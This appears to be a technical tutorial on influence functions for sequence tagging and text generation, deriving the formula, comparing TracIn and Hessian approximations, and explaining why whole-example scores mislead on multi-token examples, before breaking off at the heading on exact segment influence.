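# Influence functions for sequence tagging and text generation

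## What influence functions compute, and how tagging and generation differ from classification

Influence functions trace a machine-learning model's prediction back to its training data. For a given test item, they assign each training example a score that estimates, without retraining, how the model's loss on the test item would change if the training example had slightly more weight. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, when Hampel, Jaeckel, Cook and others wanted to know how far a single observation could move an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and researchers have since used it on text classifiers, taggers, translation systems and large language models.

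Suppose a system that marks names in news text labels "Manchester United" as a place, when it is a football club. The training data may be the cause. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes this error. In a standard corpus of news stories, city names inside club names tend to be labeled as locations, and a model trained on the corpus repeats the mistake. A good attribution method would rank those training sentences highest.

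### Deriving the formula

A model has parameters $\theta$, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$; for a model that outputs probabilities, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

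The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the vector of first derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. It measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.

The direct way to measure an example's effect is the retraining test: remove the example, train again, and see how the loss on the test item has changed. That takes one training run per example, which nobody can afford for a large model. Koh and Liang replace it with a derivative. Give the training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the parameters become

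$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, hence

$$0=\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon).$$

Now write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ for the shift in the parameters and expand both terms to first order around $\hat\theta$:

$$0\approx\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta.$$

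The first term vanishes because $\hat\theta$ already minimises $R$. Since $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, the product $\epsilon\nabla^2L\,\Delta$ is of order $\epsilon^2$ and drops out too. What remains is $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The chain rule then turns a shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on a test item $z'$:

$$I(z,z')=\frac{dL(z',\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

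Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training gradient, which acts as a push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, and the test gradient converts the movement into a change in loss. The same push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss on the rest of the data has little curvature. The mean provides a simple check. The loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ has gradient $\theta-x$ and Hessian 1, so the influence of an observation $x$ on the mean $\mu$ is $x-\mu$, which is the textbook result in *The Statistical Compass* (2026).

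A positive $I$ means that extra weight on $z$ raises the test loss, so $z$ is an opposing example; a negative $I$ marks a supporting one. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, which cancels the example's own share of the average. The estimated effect of removal is therefore $-\tfrac1N I(z,z')$, so removing a supporting example raises the estimated loss. Papers differ on which of these quantities they report. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, put a minus sign in front of the derivative so that positive scores mean support, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also drop the minus sign from the formula. The terms "supporting" and "opposing", which Han and colleagues use, mean the same thing under either sign convention.

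### A worked example

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, to the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 7). With the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$, the best slope is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=28/14=2$. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, or 14/3. At the best slope, the gradients $-x(y-\theta x)$ of the three points are 1, 2 and −3, which add up to zero, as they must at a minimum.

Let the test point be (2, 5). The line predicts 4, so the test loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −2. For the third training point the formula gives $I=-(-2)\cdot\tfrac{3}{14}\cdot(-3)=-9/7$. The point supports the test answer, and its removal should raise the loss by a third of 9/7, about 0.43. Refitting on the other two points shows what really happens:

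| Point removed | Change in slope, estimated | Change in slope, refit | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.071 | +0.077 | −0.143 | −0.142 |
| (2, 3) | +0.143 | +0.200 | −0.286 | −0.320 |
| (3, 7) | −0.214 | −0.600 | +0.429 | +1.920 |

The estimates all have the correct sign and ranking. Their size is accurate for the first point but much too small for the third, because the formula keeps the Hessian of the full data set even though removing a point also removes some of the curvature. The first point contributes only 1 of the 14 units in $\sum x^2$, while the third contributes 9, so removing the third moves the slope 14/5 times as far as estimated.

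In a data set of fifty thousand examples, a single example rarely has much effect, but a group can. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models. The influence estimates ranked the groups almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually understated the effect of removing them, so influence scores are more reliable for ranking data than for measuring the size of its effect.

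### What the derivation assumes

Two steps above assume conditions that the regression meets and a neural network generally does not. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero only if training has reached a minimum. The inverse $H^{-1}$ exists, and describes a minimum, only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks have many equally good solutions, with flat directions between them, and engineers usually stop training early. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the inverse exists.

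Papers disagree on how accurately influence functions predict the effect of retraining a neural network. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network that had not converged, on images of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, report that predictions match retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Part of the difference comes from what counts as retraining. Koh and Liang continued from the parameters they already had, whereas the usual test starts again from random ones and may well end in a different solution.

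Bae and colleagues split the mismatch into five parts. The three largest come from this difference in starting point, the pull of the damping term towards the old parameters, and the unfinished training. The other two, from the first-order expansion and from solving for $H^{-1}$ inexactly, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. They interpret the formula as a fairly accurate estimate of how the model would shift if it had to accommodate the change while keeping its other predictions roughly where they are. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a related conclusion, that the estimates hold for a limited stretch of further training on the altered loss and then become less accurate. For a neural tagger or language model, a high score is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of a small nudge to the existing model than about the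 model that training without the example would have produced.

### Cheaper substitutes

The Hessian of a large model is too big to store or invert, so many researchers leave it out and use the gradient dot product, $\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. It has no minus sign, so a positive value means support. In the regression example, the three products are −2, −4 and 6. The ranking is the same as before because the model has one parameter, so its Hessian is a single positive number.

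With more parameters, the Hessian can change whether a training example appears to support or oppose a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Without the Hessian, every training seven appeared to support a test seven, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images of the same class is never negative either. In fact, many of the training sevens opposed it.

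TracIn reaches the same product by another route. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happens during training. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with step size $\eta$, moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and to first order this lowers the test loss by $\eta\,\nabla L(z',\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Adding up these reductions over every step that used $z$ gives the example's total contribution. Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so the usable version takes the sum over $k$ saved copies of the parameters, the checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

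$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z',\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

TracIn needs neither a minimum nor an inverse. It also measures something slightly different from the retraining test. If a training set contains the same sentence twice, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, so the retraining test gives each copy a score near zero. TracIn credits both copies with the loss they removed during training. With any dot-product score, an example with an unusually large gradient tends to score high for every test item, so Sindlinger and colleagues scale the scores by the lengths of the gradients.

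Any of these methods should at least beat a search engine. The usual baseline is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for text length. BM25 uses no information about the model, so if it finds the relevant training sentences as well as a gradient method does, the gradients have added little to word overlap.

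### One label, many labels, or a text

So far $z'$ could be anything with a loss, but tasks differ in how many decisions that loss covers. A classifier gives one label to a whole input, such as "positive" for a film review, and a regression model gives one number. In both cases, the loss and the influence score concern a single decision.

Sequence tagging gives a label to every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The standard case is named entity recognition, which finds the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person (PER), organisation (ORG) and location (LOC). Names can run over several words, so taggers use begin-inside-outside tags. B- marks the first word of a name, I- marks any further word of it, and O marks everything else. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give this example:

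| Jane | Villanueva | of | United | Airlines | Holding | discussed | the | Chicago | route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-LOC | O |

With $n$ entity types there are $2n+1$ tags. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the news corpus behind the "Manchester United" example, which has four types (the fourth is "miscellaneous") and thus nine possible tags. Its English training set has 203,621 tokens in 14,987 sentences, or about fourteen labels per sentence.

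These labels depend on one another: I-PER makes sense after B-PER and none after O. The usual model for such dependence is the linear-chain conditional random field, or linear-chain CRF, which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in 2001. It scores a whole sequence of labels $y$ for a sentence $x$ of $m$ tokens at once. In the version that Jain and colleagues use, a neural network $F$ first turns each token into a vector $F(x)_t$. A matrix $W$ turns that vector into one score per label, and a second matrix $T$ holds a score for each pair of adjacent labels:

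$$s(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big(WF(x)_t\big)_{y_t}+\sum_{t=2}^{m}T_{y_{t-1},y_t},\qquad p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(x,y')}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible labelling, about 3.5 billion of them for the ten words above with nine tags. An algorithm can still compute it quickly by working along the sentence one token at a time, because each label interacts only with its neighbours. The training loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, is a single number for the sentence and does not split into one term per label. If the model takes "Manchester" for the beginning of a location, the pair score for B-LOC followed by I-LOC can lead it to label "United" as part of that location too. Segment influence therefore needs a conditional loss and a marginal loss to remove the labels of one entity, because the training loss has no separate term for them to delete.

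Generation produces a text one token after another. Translation and summarisation systems do this given a source text $x$, and a language model does it given a prompt or nothing at all. The probability of the output is a product in which each token depends on those before it, and the loss is a sum:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x),\qquad L=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

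In text generation, the loss is a sum with one term per output token. If a model gives the three tokens of an output the probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01, their losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 4.61, and the last token accounts for 85% of the total. To find which training examples influenced the last token, one could take the gradient of its term alone, but the common practice is to take the gradient of the whole sum, for both training and test examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), for instance, defines a training example as an entire sequence of text, so one gradient covers every token in it.

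## Why one score per training example suits classification and misleads on sequences

A training example for a classifier has one label, which contributes one term to the training loss. If someone labels a favourable film review "negative", removing the review removes only that mistake. A training sentence for a tagger may have one wrong label and thirteen correct ones, so removing the sentence to get rid of the mistake also removes the thirteen correct labels.

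### Two labels against countless texts

The test side of classification is just as simple when there are only two labels. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. A training example that raises the right label's probability to 0.4 must lower the wrong label's to 0.6, because the two add up to one.

Influence scores obey the same constraint. Let $p$ be the probability of the right label. The loss on the right label is $-\log p$, with gradient $-\nabla p/p$, and the loss on the wrong label is $-\log(1-p)$, with gradient $\nabla p/(1-p)$. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so for every training example

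$$I_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,I_{\text{right}}.$$

With two labels, a training example that supports one opposes the other. Contrast scores a training example by its effect on the wrong output minus its effect on a corrected output. Here that difference is $-I_{\text{right}}/(1-p)$, which is just $I_{\text{right}}$ on another scale, so contrast adds no information.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, make this argument in words and extend it to tasks with a few classes, where it holds only roughly. With three classes, the probabilities of the right label and a wrong label can both rise, for example from 0.20 to 0.25 and from 0.50 to 0.52, while the third falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

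A training example can easily raise the probability of both a correct text and a wrong one, because there are countless other texts whose probability can fall. Suppose a summariser gives the correct summary of a football report a probability of 0.02, and gives 0.05 to a summary that differs only in naming the wrong country. Training on an article in the same style might raise these to 0.03 and 0.075, while the total for all other summaries falls from 0.93 to 0.895. Real texts have far smaller probabilities, which leaves even more room for both to rise. The article supports the correct summary, but the wrong one is still two and a half times as probable. A high score for supporting the correct text is therefore not evidence that a training example helps to prevent the error.

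### What one score achieves in text classification

Han and colleagues tested whole-example influence on BERT, a neural network that learns general patterns of language before engineers adapt it to a task. They adapted it to two tasks, with 10,000 training examples each. In the first, the model decided whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and it got 89.6% right. In the second, natural language inference, it decided whether one sentence followed from another, and it got 84.6% right. To reduce computation, they trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer. Scoring all 10,000 examples for one test input still took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

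For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model and measured how much the probability of the original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random starting points.

| Tenth of the data removed | Change in probability, sentiment (%) | Change in probability, inference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most opposing | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
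| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

Removing the supporting examples had by far the largest effect in both tasks. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker, because on the inference task the range for their removal overlaps with the ranges for random examples and for examples with scores near zero. The test also removes a thousand examples at a time, so it supports the ranking of large groups more than any individual score. It also doesn't show that gradients are necessary, because searching for similar training examples is a competing method that needs less compute on classification tasks.

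Han and colleagues then used the scores to look for a shortcut in the model's reasoning. Earlier researchers had suspected that inference models rely on word overlap, so that they tend to answer that the second sentence follows from the first if it reuses the same words. One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most supported the model's answer were about unrelated topics, including one in which both sentences were "Because you're having fun".

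To measure the pattern, they plotted each training pair's word overlap against its influence and fitted a quadratic curve. A positive coefficient means overlap is higher among both strongly supporting and strongly opposing pairs. The coefficient was about 0.0033 on test pairs designed to have complete overlap, whether the model answered "follows" or "does not follow", compared with 0.00065 on ordinary pairs. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of some designed pairs, the overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They caution that finding a shortcut among the influential examples does not prove that the model used it.

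The alternative method in their comparison highlights the important words of the test input. It agreed with influence functions on sentiment, where single words often decide the answer, but not on inference. Word overlap is a property of a pair of sentences, not of any single word, so a score for the entire training pair is well suited to finding it.

### How accurate the scores are when there is only one label

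Influence estimates may be wrong even when they score the right unit. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared estimated with measured effects across a range of classifiers. They started with networks that identify iris flowers from a few measurements, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the effects measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered the correlation.

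On images of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for Koh and Liang's network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. It also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 in a separate experiment with the small network. Some of the patterns did not hold on other data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one network had a higher correlation without weight decay (0.73) than with it (0.63).

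Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images. However, the retraining test was unreliable. When they continued training for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of one photograph.

Bae and colleagues argue that this extra training is a nuisance and should not count against influence functions. They propose a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $f(\theta,x_i)$ the model's output for training input $x_i$. Removing example $z$ then means finding

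$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1N L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises departures from the model's existing predictions. For the usual classification loss, this amounts to training on those predictions instead of the original labels. The second term removes $z$, and the third, with damping constant $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Since $\theta^s$ already minimises the first and third terms, further training has no effect unless an example is removed.

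For several networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared influence estimates with this target and with two kinds of retraining. The rank correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from the beginning | Retraining from current parameters | Proximal Bregman target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
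| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

So the scores are far from random, and Bae and colleagues found that the proximal target can itself identify mislabelled examples. This is less useful to someone who plans to delete data and retrain, because the relevant column for that is the first, where the correlations are close to zero.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines how researchers validate influence estimates. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), that paper attributes part of the estimates' fragility to the design of the evaluation. Random initialisation and random data order add further noise.

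*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes that noise by fixing both the initialisation and the order. It also replaces the Hessian formula with an exact calculation that does not assume training reached a minimum. Each training example's loss is multiplied by a weight, so the final test loss is a function of all these weights. The method starts from the trained model and works backwards through every training step, using the chain rule to add up how each weight affected the test loss.

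They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared predicted with actual test losses. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The derivative itself therefore predicts the effect of small removals very well in a fixed training run, and the older methods did poorly largely because of how they approximate it.

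This accuracy takes three to five times as much compute per test item as training the model, and it falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard procedures do not. The method could in principle use one weight per token, but Ilyas and Engstrom use one per example.

Hong and colleagues tested whether influence estimates that use less compute improve when the Hessian is more accurate. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting. The exact Hessian and a close relative, the Gauss-Newton matrix, gave the best scores. A version that ignores interactions between layers came next, followed by two versions that also compress each layer's part of the matrix into a product of two smaller ones. Of these two, EK-FAC, which corrects the scaling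 of the simpler K-FAC, did somewhat better. The differences narrowed as training approached a minimum.

The networks in that study are tiny, but Sindlinger and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-2-style language models. They trained pairs of models, one with and one without the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence scores recovered those sentences. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and leaving out the Hessian gave the weakest results.

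### Whole-example influence as a double sum

Better derivatives and better Hessians still produce one number per example. For a text, that number has many parts. Let a training text $z$ have $n$ tokens with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, and let a test text $z'$ have $m$ tokens with losses $\ell'_1,\dots,\ell'_m$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

$$I(z,z')=-\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{m}\nabla\ell'_t\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_s\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{s=1}^{n}I_{st},\qquad I_{st}=-\nabla\ell_t'^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_s.$$

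$I_{st}$ is the effect of training token $s$ on test token $t$. A training sentence of 20 tokens and a test sentence of 15 have 300 such effects, and whole-example influence is their sum. The token score of training token $s$ is its contribution to that sum, $\sum_t I_{st}$.

Splitting a training text's influence into one score per token adds no approximation to those already in the influence formula. A training text is in effect a group of token predictions, and Koh and colleagues use the same additivity for groups of examples, whose influence on a test loss is the sum of the members' influences.

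A linear-chain CRF has no separate loss for each label, but its gradient is still a sum over positions. Each position contributes the difference between the model's expectation there and the training labels. A CRF tagger's score for a whole example therefore also combines the effects of right and wrong labels.

### Cancellation and dilution in the training text

Suppose a tagger makes an error, and we score the training sentences by their effect on the loss for the correct label. Sentence A has one mislabelled token, which raises the loss a lot, and 19 correctly labelled tokens that lower it slightly. Sentence B has 20 correctly labelled tokens, each of which happens to raise the loss slightly.

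| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | one at +0.90, 19 at −0.05 | 20 at +0.02 |
| Total | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| Average | −0.0025 | +0.02 |
| Largest token score | +0.90 | +0.02 |

Anyone who ranks the two examples by total score will inspect B first and find nothing to correct. A's total makes it look slightly helpful, so its faulty label stays in the data.

We can estimate the effect of the mistake with the removal formula, which multiplies a score by $-1/N$. Deleting B should lower the test loss by $0.40/N$, and deleting A should raise it by $0.05/N$. Removing only the faulty label from A should lower it by $0.90/N$, more than twice the reduction from deleting B.

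A ranks below B because its positive and negative token scores offset one another. Dilution can hide the same token even when no scores are negative. If A's other 19 tokens all scored zero, its total would be +0.90, and it would rank above B. But a sentence of 50 tokens at +0.02 each would total +1.00 and rank above A. Averaging does not solve the problem, because a +0.90 token in a 100-token text whose other tokens score zero gives an average of only 0.009, less than half of B's.

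Ranking by the largest token score would find A in this example, but token scores in real data are noisy estimates, and the largest of many noisy estimates is often too high. The problem does occur in taggers. When Jain and colleagues planted a misleading pattern in a tagger's training data, whole-example influence ranked an affected sentence first only 26.3% of the time.

### Several predictions in one test score

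The score also combines the predictions for all the tokens in a test text. Suppose a tagger gets nine tokens right and one wrong in a test sentence. A training sentence raises the loss on the correct label of the misread token by 0.30 and lowers the loss on each of the other nine by 0.04. Its total effect on the loss is $0.30 - 9 \times 0.04 = -0.06$, so it counts as supporting even though it contributes to the only error.

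For generated text, the result also depends on whether we compute the loss on the model's own output or on a corrected text. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. If the model assigns a token probability $p$, the derivative of that token's loss with respect to its own raw score is $p-1$. A wrong word that the model chose with probability 0.9 therefore has a derivative of size 0.1, whereas a harmless word with probability 0.4 has one of size 0.6. If we use the loss on the model's own output, the harmless word may contribute far more to the gradient than the error we want to explain. If we use the loss on a corrected text, the correct word has a large derivative because the model gave it a low probability.

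Contrasting two texts that differ in one word reduces the mixing, since they share most of their other predictions. How much this helps depends on what is being tested. Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and compared the contrast ranking with one based on the correct sentence alone. The two rankings were fairly close for facts and for constructions such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns, and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough.

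### Sensitivity to length

Texts also differ in length, and every way of combining token gradients treats length differently. Suppose that the token gradients in a training text all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that the test gradient matches exactly one of them. The text's score, with the Hessian left out, is then:

| Way of combining token gradients | Text of 4 tokens | Text of 400 tokens |
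|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Either, scaled to length 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The sum preserves the matching token's contribution but also adds the contributions of all the other tokens. If the test gradient overlaps by 0.01 with each of those tokens, they add 0.03 to the short text's score and 3.99 to the long text's, about four times the contribution of the match.

Averaging gradients over tokens favours short texts. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing data to train a language model to follow instructions, averages the token gradients within each example. Longer answers have smaller average gradients, so comparing examples by dot product gave short ones too much weight and led to markedly worse results. *LESS* therefore uses cosine similarity, which scales every gradient to norm 1.

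Scaling removes the differences in overall gradient length, but the value in the last row of the table is still ten times higher for the short text, because a relevant token makes up a larger share of it. Sindlinger and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for the sources of facts in models trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences per fact, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence.

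### A correct answer to a coarser question

The total of −0.05 is the right estimate of the effect of deleting sentence A. Deletion removes 19 useful labels along with the bad one, so the test loss should hardly change. One could therefore argue that nothing is wrong with whole-example influence.

The defence holds for someone who must decide whether to keep or drop entire documents, perhaps because a publisher has withdrawn permission. That decision depends on each document's total score rather than the scores of its tokens. In classification the choice between the two hardly arises, because deleting an example and deleting its label have the same effect.

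But people who debug a tagger or a summariser usually want to know which label or phrase led to a particular error. The total cannot tell them, because −0.05 could come from sentence A or from 20 tokens at −0.0025 each. A low total is therefore not evidence that every part of the example is harmless.

The defence is weaker for length. Either the sum or the average can correctly estimate the effect of deletion for a given model, depending on how the training loss combines tokens. Cosine similarity discards the size of the gradient, so it does not estimate the effect of deletion, though it may still be useful for ranking.

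This mismatch is separate from estimation error, and fixing one does not fix the other. If the token scores in the example are exact, an exact derivative like the one Ilyas and Engstrom calculate would still give sentence A a total of −0.05. A token score from a crude Hessian is for the right unit but may have the wrong size or sign. Basu and colleagues disagree with Bae and colleagues about how the model should respond once an example is removed, and that disagreement arises even when each example has a single label.

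We can distinguish the two problems by retraining. If we delete a whole sentence, retrain, and the test loss doesn't change by the amount the sentence's total predicts, the estimate is inaccurate. If the prediction holds, we can restore the sentence, remove only the suspect label and retrain again. For sentence A, deleting the whole sentence would barely change the test loss, while removing only the suspect label would lower it by about $0.90/N$.

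## Segment influence: removing part of an example's labels

A CRF's loss has no separate term for each label, so removing one label from a training sentence while keeping the rest requires a way to train on a sentence with missing labels. Jain and colleagues first define this kind of training, then use it to define segment influence.

In the training sentence "Leeds beat Arsenal", labeled B-LOC, O, B-ORG, the first label is wrong because Leeds is a football club here. Deleting the word "Leeds" would remove the bad label, but it would also change the context that the neural network uses to interpret "beat" and "Arsenal". Changing the label to O would train the model to treat "Leeds" as not a name, which is also wrong. Jain and colleagues keep all three words and delete only the first label, so the model still learns from the other two labels while the label for "Leeds" is left unspecified.

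### Training with a gap in the labels

Let the segment run from token $a$ to token $b$ of a training sentence $z=(x,y)$. Write $y_{[a,b]}$ for the labels inside it and $y_{-[a,b]}$ for all the others. A CRF gives probabilities to complete labellings, so the probability of the remaining labels is a sum over every way of filling the gap:

$$p(y_{-[a,b]}\mid x)=\sum_{y'_a}\cdots\sum_{y'_b}p\big(y_{-[a,b]},\,y'_a,\dots,y'_b\mid x\big).$$

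With nine possible tags, a gap of one token can be filled in nine ways and a gap of three tokens in 729. Training on a sentence with a gap raises the total probability of all the possible fillings, without specifying which one is right.

Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2008), in *Training Conditional Random Fields Using Incomplete Annotations*, developed this technique for annotators who label only part of a text. They mainly tested it on Japanese, which is written without spaces between words, so software has to find the word boundaries. A CRF trained on everyday conversation scored 96.84 on other conversations but only 92.3 on a medical reference manual. (The score combines the share of true words the system finds with the share of its words that are correct.) They then added between 100 and 1,000 medical terms with marked boundaries, leaving the rest of each sentence unlabelled.

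Summing over the possible labels for the gaps did significantly better than filling them with the old model's best guess. It also beat a simpler classifier that predicts each boundary separately and skips the unlabelled ones. A second experiment used words that the annotators of a standard English corpus had left with two possible parts of speech, such as verb or adjective for "pending". With the smaller of two training sets, summing over both options gave an average accuracy of 73.1% on these words, compared with 71.6% to 72.7% for choosing one option by a fixed rule or discarding the sentences. The gain is modest, but these experiments resemble segment influence, where a few sentences are incompletely labelled among many complete ones.

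### The marginal loss and the conditional loss

The probability of a full labelling is the probability of the remaining labels times the probability of the segment's labels given the remaining ones. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\underbrace{-\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{joint loss } L(z)}=\underbrace{-\log p(y_{-[a,b]}\mid x)}_{\text{marginal loss } ML(z^{-[a,b]})}\;\underbrace{-\log p(y_{[a,b]}\mid y_{-[a,b]},x)}_{+\ \text{conditional loss } CL(z^{[a,b]})}.$$

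The joint loss is the CRF's ordinary training loss for the sentence. The marginal loss measures how badly the model predicts the remaining labels when the segment's labels could be anything. The conditional loss measures how badly it predicts the segment's labels given all the others. Deleting the segment's labels therefore means replacing the joint loss with the marginal loss, or equivalently, subtracting the conditional loss from the joint loss.

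Suppose a sentence has two tokens and a model chooses between LOC and O for each, with these probabilities:

| | Second token LOC | Second token O |
|---|---|---|
| First token LOC | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First token O | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The labels in the training data are LOC, LOC, so the joint loss is $-\ln 0.5=0.693$. If we delete the second label, the first label's probability is $0.5+0.2=0.7$ and the marginal loss is 0.357. The probability of the second label given the first is $0.5/0.7=0.714$, so the conditional loss is 0.336, and the two losses add up to 0.693. We can do the same for the first label:

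| Label removed | Marginal loss | Conditional loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $-\ln 0.7=0.357$ | $-\ln(0.5/0.7)=0.336$ | 0.693 |
| First | $-\ln 0.6=0.511$ | $-\ln(0.5/0.6)=0.182$ | 0.693 |

Each row adds up, but the conditional losses of the two tokens do not add up to the joint loss. Their sum is 0.519 (before rounding), which is 0.174 too low. The sum falls short because the two labels make each other more likely. If they were independent, the model would give LOC, LOC a probability of $0.7\times0.6=0.42$ instead of 0.5, and the difference in loss is $\ln(0.5/0.42)=0.174$. Each conditional loss is computed with the other label known, so neither includes the information that the labels share.

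The sum of the single-label conditional log probabilities is called the pseudolikelihood. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) describes it as a training objective for CRFs that takes less computation but performs poorly more often than not, so its difference from the real loss matters in practice.

Influence depends linearly on the gradient of the training loss, so it has the same gap, and the influences of a sentence's tokens in a CRF do not generally add up to the influence of the whole sentence. A CRF token's score estimates the effect of deleting that label while keeping every other label, whereas a token's score in text generation is a share of a total. We could force the CRF scores to add up by deleting labels one after another, but the split would depend on the order. The second label in the example accounts for 0.336 of the loss if we delete it first and 0.511 if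 we delete it last.

### Exact segment influence

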